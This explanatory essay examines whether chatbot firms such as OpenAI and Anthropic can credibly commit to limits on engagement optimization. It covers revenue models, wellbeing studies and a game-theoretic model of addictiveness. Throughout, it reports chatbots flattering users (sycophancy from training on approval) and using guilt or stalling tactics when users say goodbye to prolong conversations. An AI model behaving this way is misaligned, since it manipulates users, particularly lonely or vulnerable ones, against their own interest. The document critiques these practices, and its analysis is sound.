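# Can Chatbot Firms Credibly Commit to Limits on Engagement Optimization?

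## Engagement, and what makes a promise credible

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on large language models, which learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. Engagement is how often and how long people use a chatbot, and firms measure it in minutes, messages, or days on which a person returns. Engagement optimization means choosing a model's training, its behaviour or the app's features because they raise engagement, whether or not the user benefits.

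The last clause of that definition matters because a firm that fixes a slow app will also see people return more often, and nobody objects to that. The dispute is about changes whose purpose is to make people return. Some firms have promised not to make such changes, but it is an open question whether anyone should believe them while their rivals promise nothing.

### Who sells chatbots, and how they earn money

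Companion chatbots, such as Character.AI and Replika, present a persistent character and offer the user a continuing relationship with it. Assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are general-purpose products that people use mainly for tasks and questions. The two categories overlap, because some people also use assistants for emotional support, advice or companionship. *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, cites survey figures showing that one adult in ten uses a chatbot for emotional support or advice and one in 25 for companionship.

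Companion firms often offer their basic product for free. Character.AI charges $9.99 a month for a premium plan. According to a Pennsylvania Department of State complaint against the company, the plan gives subscribers priority access, shorter delays and a way to skip the waiting room. People want these benefits after many hours of use, so the heaviest users are the most likely to subscribe. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) cites an estimate from the advertising-quality firm Deepsee.io that fewer than 5% of users across companion apps subscribe. Character.AI has also sought revenue from users who don't subscribe, introducing advertisements in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026.

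Each source of income rewards engagement differently. Advertisers pay for attention, so every extra minute gives the firm another chance to show an advertisement. In-app purchases work similarly, since people have more occasions to buy when they spend more time in the app. A flat monthly fee creates mixed incentives, because a daily habit makes a subscriber more likely to renew, but each extra message uses computing power and brings in no extra revenue.

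Character.AI shows that very high engagement doesn't guarantee profit. Liu (2026), in *一家AI明星公司申请破产*, reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that, according to a former chief executive, the company had more than 20 million monthly users who spent an average of 75 minutes a day on it. Revenue was running at just over $30 million a year, or about $1.50 per user. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays the news site 404 Media's account of a court declaration by the current chief executive, which said that computing cost $10 million a month in 2025, while total income never rose above $5.3 million a month. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. A firm with so much unpaid use has an obvious reason to sell advertising.

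Assistant firms sell monthly plans to individuals and accounts to businesses. They also have other sources of money, which for OpenAI and Anthropic means investors and for Google means a large advertising business. They still count returning users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes success at the company as partly a matter of continually increasing how many people use ChatGPT and pay for it. OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement", and a spokesperson told the reporters that the company watches whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". That may well be true of most visits, but a return visit looks the same in the data whether the person came back for a good answer or could not stay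 away.

### Three routes from engagement to the product

Engagement can shape a chatbot through training on users' ratings. The developer starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the developer's software scores the model's responses to prompts, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the things that count towards the score. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under an answer can show whether users like it, and OpenAI gave these ratings extra weight in an April 2025 update that it withdrew within days.

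A thumbs-up records only that a user liked an answer, not how long they spent using the chatbot. But people often like agreement, so training on approval can produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. Some people will return for that, so a firm could increase engagement without ever setting a target for it, and could truthfully deny having set one.

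A/B tests, in which a firm gives different users different versions of a product and compares what they do, offer a more direct route. For the April 2025 update, OpenAI's engineers built many candidate versions, kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, and tested those on some of the public. OpenAI says that in such trials it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, which of two answers people prefer, and usage patterns. By then the rate at which people came back daily or weekly had become an important measure, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. If two versions are equally accurate and safe, and the firm releases the one that brings more people back the next day, it has selected for engagement even if engagement played no part in training. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in roughly a year, so a slight preference for engagement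 in each choice can add up.

App features can raise engagement without any change to the model. A notification prompts the user to return to the phone. A streak counts the consecutive days someone has used the app and resets to zero after a missed day, so taking a day off feels like a loss. Companion apps also use cues that make the output seem to come from a person. Court documents from a 2024 Texas case, which Rijo summarises, list examples at Character.AI, including typing indicators, programmed pauses and an occasional "um".

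The Congressional Research Service describes a 2025 study in which several chatbots responded to users' farewells with tactics for prolonging the conversation. Users who got these replies stayed longer than those who got a plain farewell. Features can also encourage users to pause. For example, ChatGPT now suggests a break during long sessions.

### Why more use may be bad for some people

The worry is mostly about a minority of users, for whom a chatbot may replace other people or become something they feel they need. Flattery could make either problem worse. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to it. With 800 million weekly users, that came to about 1.2 million people.

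*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, describes a survey with 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from people who had on some day been among the thousand heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode. The researchers also used software to search more than three million conversations for emotional cues such as pet names and requests for support. Most of the heavy users almost never produced such cues. The cues appeared regularly among the top tenth, and in more than half of the conversations of a few people.

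The same team recruited 2,539 people for a trial and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days; 981 finished. The team randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic, which made nine groups. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use that harms the user.

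*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the full analysis of the trial. The main finding was that participants who spent longer with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, socialized less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. These associations were weak. The correlation between time spent and change in socializing was −0.22, so time accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change between people.

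The trial can't establish whether the extra time caused the harm. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the topic, but participants chose how long to continue after the first five minutes. People with less active social lives may simply have chatted more. There is weak evidence for this, since participants who socialized less at the start used the chatbot slightly more. Phang and colleagues write that this part of their analysis "cannot identify causal relationships". The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the holidays could explain the fall in average loneliness over the month as well as ChatGPT could.

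Because people were assigned at random, the study does support a conclusion about how the chatbot's design affected the time they spent using it. People with the engaging voice used the chatbot for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 minutes for the neutral voice and 4.35 for text. The two voices differed in the written instructions given to the model. The difference in use between them is small, but it suggests that a firm may have to change very little to hold people longer.

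A more recent experiment comes closer to the causal question because it assigned use at random. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, had 625 active ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, and the difference remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. They also saw more people in person, in part because they asked other people for help they would otherwise have sought from a chatbot. The effect was modest, but 84% of the participants used AI mostly for productivity, so even ordinary use seems to leave people with somewhat less company, before anyone tries to increase that use.

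The evidence on companion chatbots is still correlational, and it links well-being to why people use them as well as how much. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2026) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI and examined chat histories that 237 of them donated. In the survey, heavier use went with higher well-being, except among the 12% of respondents who gave companionship as their main purpose. They reported lower well-being than others who used the app just as intensively, and the gap was wider among the heaviest users.

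Sharing private thoughts and feelings with other people tends to go with better well-being. The study's most striking result is that among people who came to Character.AI for companionship, a greater willingness to confide in it went with lower well-being (a slope of about −0.30). Among those who used it for other purposes, it went with very slightly higher well-being (0.08). This reversal was clear when the researchers grouped people by their stated purpose, but too weak to distinguish from chance when they grouped them by how they described their relationship with the chatbot. Because the survey was taken at a single moment, it can't show whether confiding in a chatbot makes people unhappy or whether people who are already unhappy are more likely to confide in one. Stanford HAI's summary, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), emphasizes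 users with few friends. Zhang and colleagues found that these users were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, but found no evidence that it went worse for them than for others who did.

If heavy use is associated with well-being in some people and with problems in others, a promise to cap minutes would be crude. A promise about what the firm selects for when it trains a model or picks a version would address the concern more directly, but it would be much harder to check.

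### What makes a promise credible

A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe because the promiser would lose more than they would gain by breaking it. Suppose a builder promises to finish a kitchen by 1 June, and halfway through, someone else offers him work that would earn him an extra $300 a day. If he has only said that he will do his best, he may well leave. But if the contract lets the customer withhold $500 for each day he is late, he will stay, so the customer can rely on his promise without knowing whether he is honest.

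Four conditions make this promise credible. It is specific, because it names a date. The customer can see a breach by looking at the kitchen, and can punish one by withholding the last payment. The punishment, $500, is larger than the $300 gain from a breach.

A penalty counts for less when the promiser might escape it. Write G for the gain from a breach, L for the penalty, and p for the chance that someone notices the breach and imposes the penalty. The promise is credible when

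p × L > G.

If the customer is abroad and will find out about only half of the late days, the expected penalty falls to $250 a day, and the builder takes the other job.

Chatbot firms' promises meet these conditions unevenly. A promise of "healthy engagement" is vague, whereas a pledge never to use return rates to choose between model versions would be specific. Any user can see a notification or a clingy reply to a goodbye, but hardly anyone outside the company can see which metric it used to decide an A/B test. In that case p may be close to zero, and even an enormous fine would deter little. Customers can punish a firm by leaving, an app store by removing the app, and a regulator or court by imposing a fine or damages. Unlike the one-off $300, the firm's gain lasts as long as the extra users stay, and it is hardest to forgo when a rival is ready to take them.

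People disagree about who could impose a large enough penalty. Some think a firm can bind itself by arranging its contracts, ownership or sources of income so that a breach would hurt it. Others think firms must act together, because each firm does better by not holding back, even though all would do better if they all held back. Advocates of legal compulsion answer that only the state can punish a firm that never agreed to any limit. Still others think no limit is necessary, because adults can judge for themselves what is worth their time and can leave a product that isn't.

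## The case that a firm can bind itself

A firm can restrain itself at once, without an agreement with its rivals or a new law. OpenAI and Anthropic have both argued for some form of restraint, appealing to self-interest as much as to principle. People ask chatbots about their health, their marriages and their work, and they may stop if they suspect that the product is manipulating them. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) makes the commercial case that people whom ChatGPT helps will want it to do more and will subscribe "for the long haul".

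One claim about the condition p × L > G is that G, the gain from a breach, is small or even negative over several years, because a product that chases engagement might gain extra minutes of use now and lose paying customers later. A second claim is that the loss L would be large, because a firm can't quickly regain lost trust. If both claims are right, a promise needs very little policing, since a firm that broke it would mostly hurt itself.

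The argument that customers will punish a firm for optimizing engagement is most plausible for business customers. A company that pays for Claude to write software wants the work finished in as few messages as possible, and it can compare the results with a rival's and switch. The argument is much weaker for someone who talks to a chatbot every night because he is lonely. He may enjoy the flattery, he never sees how the product would behave without engagement optimization, and if he left he would lose the companionship he came for. So the people with the most to lose from engagement optimization are probably the least likely to punish it.

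### What the firms have promised

In a post on 4 August 2025, a little over three months after it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that it did not aim to hold people's attention. "Instead of measuring success by time spent or clicks", it cared more about whether people left having done what they came for, and it said that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. It began showing break reminders the same day. But OpenAI also wrote that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which is another measure of engagement.

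OpenAI made a firmer promise when it decided to sell advertising. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), published on 16 January, lists five principles. The first four are that advertising must serve the company's mission, that it must not influence answers, that advertisers must not see conversations, and that users must have control over their data and some way to avoid advertisements. Under the fifth, "Long-term value", OpenAI wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", and said that it ranks trust and user experience above revenue.

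The sentence on time spent is fairly specific because it names a quantity, but it leaves open what counts as optimizing. OpenAI could choose between versions of ChatGPT by how often people return, which would probably also increase the time they spend in the app, and still truthfully say that it never looked at time spent. The promise is weak on the other three conditions, because outsiders would not see which measure OpenAI had used, and OpenAI names no auditor, no penalty and nobody entitled to claim one.

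On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, built around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage in which OpenAI criticizes a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and asks the model to consider what a user might think on reflection. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the sender might regret. A fourth hour of chat in one night looks like a similar case. In the same passage, OpenAI warns the model against deciding for the user what he really wants, so the model could at most raise the matter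 and let him choose.

In *Claude is a space to think*, a post from February 2026, Anthropic promises to keep Claude free of advertising, including sponsored links beside conversations and product placements that users did not ask for. Anthropic argues that even advertisements kept out of the answers would give it an incentive to increase the time people spend with Claude and how often they return. Anthropic applies a similar idea to behaviour in Claude's constitution, the document that guides the model's training. In the version published in January 2026, it asks Claude not to foster engagement or reliance that doesn't serve the person, and to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is.

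Any user can check Anthropic's promise about advertising by opening the app, which makes it far easier to verify than OpenAI's promise about time. But it is also less direct, because it limits how Anthropic earns money. Anthropic could keep the promise and still choose between versions of Claude by how many people come back.

Google, Meta, xAI, Replika and Character.AI do not appear to have made comparable promises. Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that Google had no plans to put advertisements in Gemini, but Google could change those plans. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and advertisements it shows them. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded Replika, has argued that companion chatbots should aim for human flourishing rather than engagement, but her argument does not commit Replika to anything.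 Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in late 2025 but did not change the product for adults.

### Four ways to tie a firm's hands

A firm that wants people to believe its promise has to make breaking it harmful to the firm or less rewarding. It can do this through its source of income, a published specification, its corporate form, or the law on deceptive claims.

A firm can reduce G by choosing revenue that doesn't depend on attention. Anthropic says it earns its money from enterprise contracts and paid subscriptions. A flat fee doesn't reward longer sessions, and in one economic model, charging a price removes the incentive to make a service addictive.

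This works only while the firm keeps the same business model, and Anthropic has left itself room to change. "Should we need to revisit this approach", it writes, it will be transparent about its reasons. Still, a change would be hard to hide. Anthropic would need a sales team, advertisers and a system for placing ads, and users would see the ads on the first day. A reversal would also be more embarrassing now that Anthropic has paid for Super Bowl commercials that mocked advertising in chatbots and told a huge audience that its own product has none. The commercials put some of its reputation at stake, much as the builder in the earlier example put up his last payment.

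**A published specification** can raise p, the chance of a penalty, because it gives outsiders a standard to compare the product with. OpenAI argued in March 2026 that publishing a description of intended behaviour helps people identify and question what its models do. If ChatGPT answered a goodbye by making the user feel guilty, the user could post a screenshot next to the specification's lines on human agency. OpenAI (2025) also gave itself a selfish reason to care about such posts by listing protection from legal and reputational harm among the aims of the October 2025 version.

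But a specification for a model's replies doesn't cover notifications or streaks, or determine which of two acceptable versions the company should release. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully meet the new Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report. That is candid, but it makes the Spec a target, and critics can't easily call a missed target a broken promise. OpenAI can also rewrite the Spec whenever it likes.

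OpenAI's business and Anthropic are public benefit corporations. Their directors must weigh a stated public benefit, and the interests of people the business affects, alongside shareholders' profits. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, and a trust with no financial stake in the company can choose a majority of Anthropic's board.

The form protects a board that turns down revenue for users' sake, because shareholders would struggle to sue over the decision. It does much less to force a reluctant board to act. In Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, only shareholders can sue over how directors struck the balance, so users have no claim under these rules. In a private company, the shareholders who sue need at least 2% of the shares. Courts also defer to directors who were informed and had no personal interest in the outcome, unless no sensible person could have agreed with their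 decision.

A director could even cite a firm's public mission as a reason to vote for more advertising. OpenAI's first advertising principle, for example, is that advertising serves the mission of benefiting all of humanity by making AI more accessible.

The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. OpenAI's statement "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" is a factual claim about its current practice. If an internal document showed OpenAI choosing model versions by minutes of use, the claim would be false and the agency could bring a case, as it has against other firms over broken promises. A firm that makes a precise public promise therefore accepts a legal risk that a rival making no such promise avoids, which is a good reason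 to take these promises more seriously than general talk about well-being.

The weakness is that this law punishes false statements but mostly allows firms to change their policies. OpenAI could delete the sentence tonight, tell its users, and start optimizing for time tomorrow, and the old statement would have been true for as long as it was posted. The law also gives firms a reason to be vague. It would be hard to prove from internal documents that a company's engagement was not "healthy", so a cautious lawyer will prefer that word to a number.

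### How OpenAI came to sell advertising

In 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called advertising a "last resort" as a business model. The remark expressed reluctance rather than a promise, but it was the clearest public sign of the company's position. Digiday, a media and marketing trade publication, reports that in May 2025 OpenAI hired Fidji Simo, who had headed the launch of advertising in Facebook's news feed, to run its applications, and that by July Altman was saying he was "not totally against" advertisements in ChatGPT. Simo put her name to the principles of January 2026.

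OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the first trial on 9 February, covering American adults on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. In March the company reported that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them. It said it would expand the trial to Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

At first, ChatGPT advertisers paid by the number of times people saw an advertisement. In *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (5 May 2026), OpenAI announced cost-per-click pricing, under which advertisers pay only when someone clicks. It also opened a self-service site to smaller businesses and described tools that track whether a click leads to a purchase. *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (18 August 2026) announced an expansion to 31 more countries and a system that directs advertisements towards people likely to buy.

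The new pricing changed what OpenAI gains from engagement. When advertisers pay for views, a long idle conversation can earn as much as an equally long one about which laptop to buy, but when they pay for clicks, it earns almost nothing. That makes a promise about time spent somewhat easier to keep. However, OpenAI still gains from frequent visits, because more conversations create more chances for a click. It also has more reason to favour conversations that end in a purchase, which makes it harder to keep the promise that advertising does not influence answers.

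On 31 August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that advertising was bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, less than 200 days after launch. By then, most campaigns were based on clicks and other outcomes. OpenAI's finance chief put the rate at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, a day of heavy online shopping, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The higher figure may be a seasonal peak. Advertising is growing quickly but remains a small part of the company, which expects total revenue of about $35 billion for 2026.

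Meanwhile OpenAI stopped mentioning the pledge on time spent in its announcements. In February it kept the heading "Long-term value", but the text beneath now described how advertisements help people discover products. The company ended that post with a list of what "will always remain true": independent answers, private conversations and meaningful control for users. Its posts of May and mid-August restated these themes. In the post of 31 August OpenAI cited its "ads principles" and again covered labelling, independent answers, privacy and control. It did not repeat, change or withdraw the pledge on time spent.

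OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* still included the pledge "We don’t optimize for time spent" in late October 2026 and linked to the January principles. The omission in August may also be innocent, since OpenAI wrote that post largely for advertisers, who care more about reach and sales. Even so, OpenAI described three commitments as permanent, and this pledge was not among them.

None of this shows that OpenAI has broken its word. It has kept several promises that users can check. The more expensive plans remain free of ads, and people on the free plan can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages. The changes were to things the principles had left open. In January OpenAI planned to choose ads based on the current conversation and place them below answers. By February it was also using past chats, unless the user objected, and by October it was testing ads that appear while ChatGPT generates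 an image. The company had said from the start that it would refine the system, so it could make these changes without contradicting itself.

The larger problem is that the value of breaking the pledge has grown. OpenAI made the pledge before it had earned anything from advertising, when keeping it cost nothing. If a 5% increase in use raised advertising income by 5%, it would be worth $50 million a year at the August rate and $150 million at the rate after Cyber Monday. Nothing suggests that the penalty for a breach has also tripled. When OpenAI announced the principles, Reece (2026) warned that "once you’re making money with ads, it’s hard not to optimize for more ads". Anthropic makes the same prediction from the history of other advertising-funded products, though as a competitor it has an interest in saying so.

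A firm's behaviour in the first months is therefore weak evidence of whether it will keep a promise it is free to revise. Its behaviour once the promise becomes expensive to keep is more useful evidence, and the pledge on time spent has only just reached that stage.

### Free access as a defence

OpenAI tells its critics that advertising pays for ChatGPT access for people who would otherwise have less or none. More than a billion people use the product each week. AIChief reports that Altman called Anthropic "dishonest" after its Super Bowl commercials and accused it of selling an expensive product to "rich people". He wrote that "access creates agency", and that more Texans use ChatGPT for free than people in the United States use Claude.

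OpenAI also says that ads don't affect ChatGPT's answers, because they run on separate systems from the chat model and advertisers can't alter its responses. Communicate Online's *As ads come to AI chatbots, OpenAI faces test of trust* reports that the staff responsible for making money from ChatGPT say they put user trust first, followed by value to users, value to advertisers and then revenue.

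The argument about access is serious. A firm that binds itself by charging everyone excludes people who can't pay, and a firm that offers a free version without advertising has to ration it or fund it with revenue from other customers. Anthropic, which offers a free version of Claude, accepts that its choice has "tradeoffs" and that other companies might reasonably choose differently.

OpenAI would earn more when people asked for more answers even if every answer were free of commercial influence, so the argument about answers doesn't address engagement. On its free plan, someone who turns off advertisements gets fewer messages a day and, on reaching the limit, may see an offer to turn the advertisements back on. That may be a fair exchange, and the user can refuse it, but it means advertisers now pay for additional messages, which used to be only a cost on a free plan. Separate computer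 systems also don't prevent a manager who sees both sets of figures from preferring the model version that brings people back.

### Subscriptions reward return visits

Firms that don't sell advertising still gain from habits that lead subscribers to renew. Suppose a firm charges $20 a month for a plan, spends $10 a month on computing for each subscriber, and has 90% of subscribers renew each month. The average subscriber then stays for 1 / (1 − 0.90) = 10 months and brings in a profit of $100.

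If the firm gives the chatbot a clingier personality and renewals rise to 92%, the average stay becomes 1 / (1 − 0.92) = 12.5 months. If the extra conversation adds $1 a month per subscriber to computing costs, the firm makes 12.5 × $9 = $112.50 from each subscriber, so the change is profitable. It stops being profitable once the extra conversation costs more than $2 a month. A flat fee therefore discourages very long sessions but still rewards the firm for making subscribers attached to the chatbot, because attached subscribers stay longer.

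Defenders of subscriptions can fairly argue that customers also renew because a product is useful, and that paying every month gives them a regular occasion to ask whether it is worth the money. Business contracts give more protection, because the employer who pays does not want staff to spend longer than they need to on the chatbot. The defence is weaker for companion chatbots, because the customer is buying a relationship and the firm has little reason to make the customer less attached.

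This also affects how much credit a firm deserves for a promise about minutes of use. If most of its income comes from flat fees, it had little interest in extra minutes anyway. It would give up more by promising not to choose models or features by how many people return. Neither OpenAI's posts on advertising nor Anthropic's contain that promise.

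## The case that firms must hold back together

A firm that keeps a promise to limit engagement optimization may lose users to rivals that made no such promise. In *From Bans to Recalls*, a Brookings Institution policy brief, Bernstein (2026) argues that any company that made its companion chatbots safe on its own would lose its users to competitors. She concludes that the law should set a minimum standard for every company. But if firms mainly fear each other, they might also solve the problem by agreeing to hold back together.

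This argument assumes a collective action problem, in which all firms would do better if they all held back, but each does better by not holding back. Chatbot firms may not be in that position. They are only if a design that keeps people longer wins time from rivals and lowers the firms' own profits once all of them have adopted it. If only users suffer, the firms gain nothing from a pact. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022), a Bank of Canada working paper, analyzes when both conditions hold for free services that earn money from attention. Its examples are social media and games, but the reasoning also applies to a chatbot that earns more when people use it more.

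### How the model works

The model has one user and several firms. Each firm gives its service away and earns an amount equal to the time the user spends on it. Its only decision is how addictive to make the service, a number d that can be zero or higher. A higher d means only that the service is less worth joining, but each further minute is more tempting once the user has joined. A chatbot that makes people feel guilty for saying goodbye is a plausible example, since few would choose it for that reason but some would stay longer because of it.

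If the user spends time a₁ on the first service, a₂ on the second, and so on, her payoff is

u(a₁, d₁) + u(a₂, d₂) + … − C(a₁ + a₂ + …).

u is the benefit she gets from one service. It rises with the time she spends there, but each extra minute adds less than the last. It falls as d rises. C is the value of what she gives up by spending her time this way, including work, sleep or company. Her total attention has a fixed limit, A. If she joins no service, her payoff is zero.

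The firms first choose d simultaneously. The user sees their choices, decides which services to join, and then divides her time among those she joins. A firm has to keep d low enough that she joins, but once she has joined, a higher d brings the firm more of her time.

Ichihashi and Kim offer two reasons why a service might be unattractive to join yet hard to stop using. One is habit. Time spent on the service today raises the amount the user needs tomorrow to feel equally satisfied, so a far-sighted person might refuse to sign up, yet keep using the service after joining. The other is personal data, which people dislike handing over but which lets a firm tailor the service to them. A companion chatbot that stores a user's confidences fits this second description quite well.

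In this model, competing firms always set d above zero. If two firms both left it at zero, the user would strictly prefer having both services to having one, because the first minutes on each are the most valuable. Either firm could then raise d slightly without losing her, and she would shift some of her time to it from the rival. Both firms have this incentive even when her total time can't grow. They keep raising d until she is indifferent between keeping each service and dropping it.

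### When competition hurts users

A monopolist has no rival to take time from. If the user would already spend all her available time on its service at d = 0, the monopolist gains nothing by raising d and leaves it at zero. Two firms competing for the same user would both choose a positive d, and she would be worse off than with a monopolist, despite having more choice.

The result reverses when the user has plenty of time. A monopolist then raises d to get more of her time, and stops only when she is about to refuse the service. With two firms, she can drop one and use the other, which limits how far either can raise d. Ichihashi and Kim prove the result for very scarce and very plentiful attention, but do not settle the cases in between.

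The paper illustrates this with the functions u = 1 − e^−(a−d) and C = 0.5a, in arbitrary units. If the user has A = 0.6 of attention, a monopolist sets d at zero and her payoff is 0.151, while two competing firms set d at about 0.070 and her payoff is 0.112. If she has A = 1.0, the monopolist sets d at about 0.307 and her payoff is zero, while two firms set d at about 0.163 and her payoff is 0.072.

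Legal scholars have had a similar disagreement. *Mapping the Scholarship of Dark Pattern Regulation* (2024), a review of research on manipulative interface design, describes one camp that blames market power for these designs and another that blames competition, because a firm that won't exploit its customers' weaknesses may lose out to one that will. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, either camp can be right, depending on how scarce attention is.

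The finding against competition depends on a technical assumption. When raising addictiveness costs the firm nothing and the user's attention is scarce, a monopolist earns the same at several levels of addictiveness, and Ichihashi and Kim assume that it picks the one the user likes best. If it picked the one she likes least, competition would help her even when her attention was scarce. The assumption is unnecessary when raising addictiveness costs the firm something.

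In the same model, firms that acted as one to maximize their joint profit would choose a lower level of addictiveness, d, than they do as competitors when attention is scarce, and the user would gain. When attention is plentiful and addictiveness is costless, they would choose a d at least as high as they do as competitors. An agreement among chatbot firms could therefore leave users worse off if the firms used it to raise profits rather than to limit addictiveness.

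### A worked example

Suppose there are two firms, X and Y, and a user with 0.6 of attention, and each firm can choose only d = 0 or d = 0.06. If both choose d = 0, the user gives each firm 0.30 of her attention, and her payoff is 2 × (1 − e^−0.30) − 0.30 = 0.218.

Now X raises d to 0.06. The user moves time towards X until the last minute on each service is worth the same to her, which happens when she spends 0.06 more on X than on Y. She spends 0.33 on X and 0.27 on Y, and her payoff falls to 0.173. She keeps using X because using Y alone would give her only 0.151. If Y also raises d to 0.06, she returns to spending 0.30 on each and her payoff falls to 0.127, 42% less than she started with.

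The firms, however, earn the same income as before, even though they have made the product worse. A pact would therefore help the user without increasing the firms' profits. It would also increase their profits if raising d had a small cost. Suppose a firm pays 0.01 in each period to raise d, perhaps for the engineers who design and test the features.

| Choices | Time spent on X and Y | Profit of X and Y after the cost | User's payoff |
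|---|---|---|---|
| Neither raises d | 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.218 |
| Only X raises d | 0.33 and 0.27 | 0.32 and 0.27 | 0.173 |
| Both raise d | 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.29 and 0.29 | 0.127 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, the simplest kind of collective action problem. If Y holds back, X earns 0.32 by raising d and 0.30 by holding back. If Y raises d, X earns 0.29 by doing the same and 0.27 by holding back. Raising d is better for X in either case, and the same is true for Y, so both raise it and each earns 0.29, although each would have earned 0.30 if both had held back.

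Ichihashi and Kim prove a more general version, in which firms can choose any d and the cost of raising it grows smoothly. If raising d is costly enough, a common cap on d increases every firm's earnings and also benefits the user. Any positive cost is enough when attention is very scarce, but the cost has to be substantial when attention is plentiful.

Making a chatbot more engaging may cost a firm little. The more engaging voice in the trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab needed only different written instructions, which cost almost nothing to change. Training a model or running large A/B tests costs more, and a firm might also count lawsuits and damage to its reputation. But for the cheapest features, such as streaks or messages that press users to stay when they say goodbye, a pact could help users a lot while adding very little to profits, so firms would have little reason to negotiate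 one.

### How quickly a breach must come to light

No firm can exceed the cap in Ichihashi and Kim's proof, but firms would be tempted to break a real agreement. If X and Y competed only once, each would break it. Firms that compete month after month can threaten to stop cooperating if a rival cheats.

Suppose both begin at d = 0, and each will switch permanently to 0.06 if it discovers that the other has cheated. Let δ, a number between zero and one, be the weight a firm puts on next period's profit compared with this period's. A firm that cheats and goes unnoticed for n periods earns 0.32 in each of them and 0.29 in every period after that. A firm that keeps the agreement earns 0.30 throughout. Weighting each stretch of time by its importance to the firm, restraint pays only if

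0.30 ≥ 0.32 × (1 − δⁿ) + 0.29 × δⁿ,

which simplifies to δⁿ ≥ 2/3.

If a period is a month and δ is 0.95, δ⁷ is about 0.70 and δ⁸ about 0.66, so the other firm must notice a breach within seven months. At the pace OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the other firm would have about three updates in which to spot the change.

The agreement depends heavily on how patient the firms are. At δ = 0.99 it can survive a breach that stays hidden for 40 months, but at δ = 0.90 it can survive only three. A firm that is running out of cash cares mostly about the next few months, so Character.AI would have been a poor partner in the year before it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. A firm that expects next year's leader to keep the market for good would also be a poor partner.

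The threat is believable in this example because once X has cheated, Y earns more by raising d than by continuing to hold back. But the user bears most of the punishment, since her payoff falls to 0.127 and stays there. The calculation also assumes that Y can tell when X has cheated. If X's daily active users climb, X may have cheated or may have released a better model, and a mistaken accusation would also end the agreement. Y would need evidence beyond the usage figures, and it is unclear how much an outsider can learn about a rival's choices.

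### Limiting time or charging a price

In Ichihashi and Kim's model, a monopolist has no reason to make its service addictive if the user's total time is capped at what she would choose if the service weren't addictive. When several firms compete, a cap on total time can reduce addictiveness but can't eliminate it, because the firms still compete for shares of the user's capped time.

A separate limit for each service does eliminate it. If neither X nor Y may take more than 0.30, neither can take time from the other, and both leave d at zero. Anyone could check such a limit by timing use, but it would also stop people whose long sessions do them no harm.

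Users can't easily produce the same result by setting their own limits. Each user is too small a part of the market to change how firms design their products, so one who sets a limit gives up some time on the service and still gets the same addictive product as everyone else.

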